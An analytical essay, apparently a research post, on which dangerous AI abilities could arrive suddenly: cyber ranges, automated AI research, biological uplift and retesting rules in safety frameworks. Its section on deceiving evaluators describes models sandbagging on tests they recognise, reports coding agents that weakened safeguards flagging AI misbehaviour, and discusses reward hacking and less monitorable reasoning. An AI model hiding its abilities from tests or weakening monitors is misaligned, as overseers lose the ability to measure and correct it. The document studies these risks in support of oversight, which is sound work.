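The third objection is that a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. As evidence, he cites misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. The scores fall as the base model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better.

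The opposite worry is that lower loss makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported somewhat less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve too. That is plausible, but it assumes that the monitors keep pace, which Pachocki's milestones would check.

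Lorica raises another problem, which is that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train. This would recreate the conditions of the backlog account. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that waited a year at a limit would have methods 2.8 times as efficient when the limit moved, and it could apply them all in its next run. Closely spaced limits would make that step smaller, as long as companies tested their models at each one.

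Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the capability of finished models, whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like an employee's, who could examine models before release. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI research while testers looked for abilities its predecessors lacked.

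## Which dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly

Testers who get only a few days with a new model have to choose what to look for, and dangerous abilities differ in how much time they leave people to react. Four tests help to sort them. A threshold in an ability matters for risk to the extent that:

1. harm needs the whole chain of steps to succeed, so a model that can do nine-tenths of the work causes little damage;
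2. attempts are cheap to repeat, so a low success rate is enough;
3. damage outpaces the response, because people need longer to fix a weakness than a model needs to exploit it;
4. evaluations would not give early warning.

The early-warning test probably matters most, since an unmeasured slope is as surprising as a jump.

### Breaking into computer networks

The best evidence of a sudden gain in a dangerous ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range as a small, weakly defended network.

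The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, the hardest. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it.

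| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even with 11 successes in a row, its true success rate could be as low as 76 percent.

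Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of defenders matters most for the test of whether an attacker can easily retry, since a failed attempt on a real network may raise an alarm. The head start shortened the chain, but it can't explain the gap between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may also reflect product line as well as age, since OpenAI sells both an Astra and a Sol in its 6.2 generation.

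### Completions and steps

The Last Ones has 32 steps, and one can score it by full completions or by the average number of steps completed. In the institute's April evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, while Mythos Preview finished three attempts out of ten. Mythos Preview therefore had a new ability when scored by completions, but its average of 22 steps was a 38 percent improvement on its predecessor's 16.

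The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that the average number of steps completed with a budget of ten million tokens rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anyone following that average could expect a model to complete every step eventually, but could not tell when.

The date was hard to predict because the steps probably differ in difficulty. If they were equally difficult, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five, and a model that averaged 22 would finish nearly half. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both finished fewer attempts than that, which suggests that a few difficult steps stopped many of the attempts. When a model learns those steps, the share of attempts it finishes can rise quickly while its average rises by only a few steps.

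Small changes to a model can be enough to give it a dangerous ability. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. Still, a developer's tests of one version may not hold for the next.

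Zero Energy is harder to score by steps, because a network without a planted route has no official list of them. A record of completions alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol gave up near the start or got stuck just before the end. The security company Irregular fills part of this gap, because it ran the same model and GPT-6 Astra on graded challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

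| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware), easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attack workflows) | 27% | 59% |

On these tests the newer model is between two and four and a half times as successful, which is a very large gain for one step between models, but the older model already had some success. A model with a 15 percent chance of success per run would fail twelve runs in a row about one time in seven. The difficulty grades need some caution, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. I think Zero Energy shows a steep rise that an all-or-nothing score made look steeper, rather than a new ability. A future release could produce the same surprise on the elite challenges, which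 neither model solved.

Pachocki links losses below 0.8 on OpenAI's code to large gains in cybersecurity. The results are consistent with that link but can't confirm it, because the models also differ in their reinforcement learning. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* quotes the institute's view that the recent gains are not limited to a single model family, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's cyber ranges.

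### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Some network attack skills improve more steeply than others. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

The whole-chain test offers a possible reason. An exploit works only if all its parts do, so progress on individual parts doesn't show until the last one is in place. Finding flaws improves more gradually, because a slightly better model finds slightly more of them and each is useful by itself. The number found also depends heavily on how much computing power people use for the search. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first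 weeks of Project Glasswing, its restricted release. That number doesn't show how much better the model was per attempt than its predecessor.

Cyber attack does badly on the response test. Anthropic writes that the bottleneck in defence has already moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Cyber attack also does badly on the cheap-retry test, since a median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and retries turn a low success rate into a high one. Developers can make retrying harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its evaluations of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusal rate would not stop a patient user whose attempts were independent, so it matters that OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them across conversations.

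The institute had good evaluations for early warning and was still surprised. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story, says that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The range, Zero Energy, is now of little use for ranking models by success rate because two of them succeed every time. Only time and cost can still show further improvement on a range like this. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 times as cheap.

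### Automating AI research

AI that does AI research is indirectly dangerous, because it could speed up the arrival of every other ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

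The improvement looks gradual. Neither group of tasks went from failure to success, and both gained a little over 20 points in seven months. Agents had a higher success rate on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so they took less than seven months to become equally good at tasks twice as long. However, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could account for some of the rise or hide a larger one.

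Success also varies widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. When abilities improve gradually but unevenly, the overall speed of research can still rise steeply near the end. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a research project ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The whole project then goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up half of the remaining work by the same factor, the project goes 5.3 times as fast, and if it speeds up all of it, 10 times. Automating the last fifth of the work therefore adds more speed than automating the first four-fifths, and when that happens depends on AI's weakest abilities. OpenAI's September report on the same subject similarly warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress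 slower than individual measures suggest.

The weakest ability of Anthropic's models seems to be judgement about what to work on. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Judgement improved more slowly. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude judged the model's suggestion better than the human's choice 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic concedes that the sample favours the models, because it contains only moments when the person's choice could have been better. Anthropic says that every ability it can measure has followed the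 same curve and that it has not yet seen the curve bend.

### Threshold, slope and feedback

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

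Whether the acceleration looks like a threshold depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the data no longer fit that explanation when unreleased models are included, and instead show continuing acceleration. I find this persuasive but not decisive, because most of the added points are recent and come from one company, and equal gains on the index may not represent equal gains in capability.

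Even if AI's research ability improves gradually, other abilities could still jump, because AI that is better at research makes the next models arrive sooner. Suppose research already runs at twice its old pace, and doubling its speed again would take two years of progress at the old pace. That doubling takes about a year. If the next one needs the same amount of progress, it takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, every one takes a year, and if it needs more than twice as much, each takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. The outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which nobody has measured well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that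 AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

The feedback could also affect architecture. Anthropic observes that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that routine work. If they can also search for new designs, such ideas may arrive more often. That would make premise 1, that a new architecture lowers loss by more than ordinary scaling would, more likely to hold in any given year.

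Warnings about AI's ability to do AI research came late, even though that ability has risen steadily. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

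### Help with biological weapons

Evaluations of biological risk come in two main kinds. Some ask the model questions that test its knowledge, its planning or its ability to work out what went wrong in an experiment. Others, called uplift studies, compare how well a group of people with access to a model does against a group with only the internet.

Models have outscored experts on question sets. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, practising virologists averaged 22 percent on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. But causing an outbreak requires someone to succeed at a long series of physical tasks, so on the whole-chain test this ability is at least as demanding as network attack. Each attempt also takes weeks instead of hours and costs far more than $168.

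Uplift studies have found much smaller effects. OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students in early 2024. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' written plans by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) had 153 novices do real, harmless laboratory work over several weeks. Four of those with access to language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6 percent).

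The trial had so few completions that it could have detected only a huge effect on the full sequence. Its results on individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did somewhat better on four out of five. A later statistical analysis estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no gain. If a 1.4-fold gain were real and applied independently to each of five tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. So the small gains in these studies don't rule out a steep rise later. The models were also from mid-2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

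The companies acted before the evidence showed a sudden jump. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent two months later, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Acting early seems right to me because vaccines and treatments take months at best. The trials that might reveal a jump also take months, and by then developers have usually released a newer model.

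### Deceiving evaluators

All these results depend on models performing as well as they can when tested. A model that could recognise a test and hold back would make the other measurements unreliable, so this ability deserves attention even if it harms nobody directly.

Suppose a model can do a dangerous task half the time, but recognises 60 percent of tests and fails those on purpose. Its measured success rate is 20 percent. Its successor can do the task 80 percent of the time but recognises 90 percent of tests, so its measured rate is 8 percent. Evaluators would see the ability declining while it was growing, and when they eventually discovered its true level, it would look like a large jump.

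Nobody has shown a released model doing this on the evaluations described above, but testers take the possibility seriously. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, which is reassuring to the extent that Astra behaves the same way outside the evaluation. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can do that without intending to deceive anyone, but it still makes monitoring less effective.

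Deception gets mixed results on the four tests. It requires a demanding chain of successes, because the model has to fool every check. If each of 100 independent checks had a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the model would escape all of them less than 1 percent of the time. This assumes the checks are independent, and a hundred variations on one test that the model has learned to recognise amount to a single check. The model also can't easily retry, since people treat it differently once they catch it. Deception does worst on the early-warning test, because the usual warning is an evaluation score, which a deceptive model might be able to fake.

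### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework defining the levels of ability at which they promise stronger protections. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity at its launch, and the AI Security Institute's results support that rating. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release, which makes sense if an ability can appear before release.

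The three frameworks set different thresholds for AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The company has to see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration has to be plausibly due to AI. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses a doubling as its example, relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or a superhuman AI research scientist.

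METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is therefore close to one threshold and far below another. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it. The quantity rises gradually and the best available measurement is too coarse to tell 1.7 from 2.1, so the date of crossing would be a matter of judgement whatever the threshold.

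### Rules on when to test again

The frameworks also have to specify how often to test models for dangerous abilities, and the early versions set the interval as a multiple of effective compute. Effective compute is the compute used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms, so switching to an architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of two counts as a doubling. The last column uses the scaling exponents of 0.093 and 0.154 from the ablation studies.

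| Framework | Test again after effective compute grows | Cut in reducible loss between tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 6–10% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 12–19% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 15–24% |

Anthropic also promised tests every three months, Google DeepMind after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and OpenAI after any major algorithmic breakthrough. These rules make sense if ability rises smoothly as loss falls. Otherwise, a model can cross a threshold between two tests. The four-fold interval is also larger than the gain from any recent change of architecture, so no such change would trigger a test by itself.

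An architecture whose efficiency gain grows with scale could go untested under a rule that requires testing when effective compute grows four-fold. The design of Chen, Vegesna and colleagues gave a 1.3-fold gain in small runs and is projected to give a 2.7-fold gain in a full-size one. A company that adopted it and doubled its chips would calculate from the small runs that effective compute had grown 2.6-fold, so it would not need to test. If the projection is right, the true increase would be 5.4-fold.

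Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use evaluations meant to make up for such gaps by raising an alarm some way below the dangerous level. How much time this gives depends on how steeply success rises between the two levels. Suppose the alarm goes off at 20 percent success and the danger begins at 60 percent. If success depends only on getting many steps right, the loss on those steps has to fall to about a third before the model gets from 20 to 60 percent, which allows plenty of time. If it depends on one missing skill, a model may pass both levels between two checkpoints of the same training run.

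The newer rules rely less on compute. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, and to smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, but somebody has to test an update to discover such a gain. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports. Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the first completion of The Last Ones all came between its February and August 2026 reports. Anthropic also tests each model before releasing it, but for a model that does AI research inside the company and is never released, the next report may be the only deadline for checking it.
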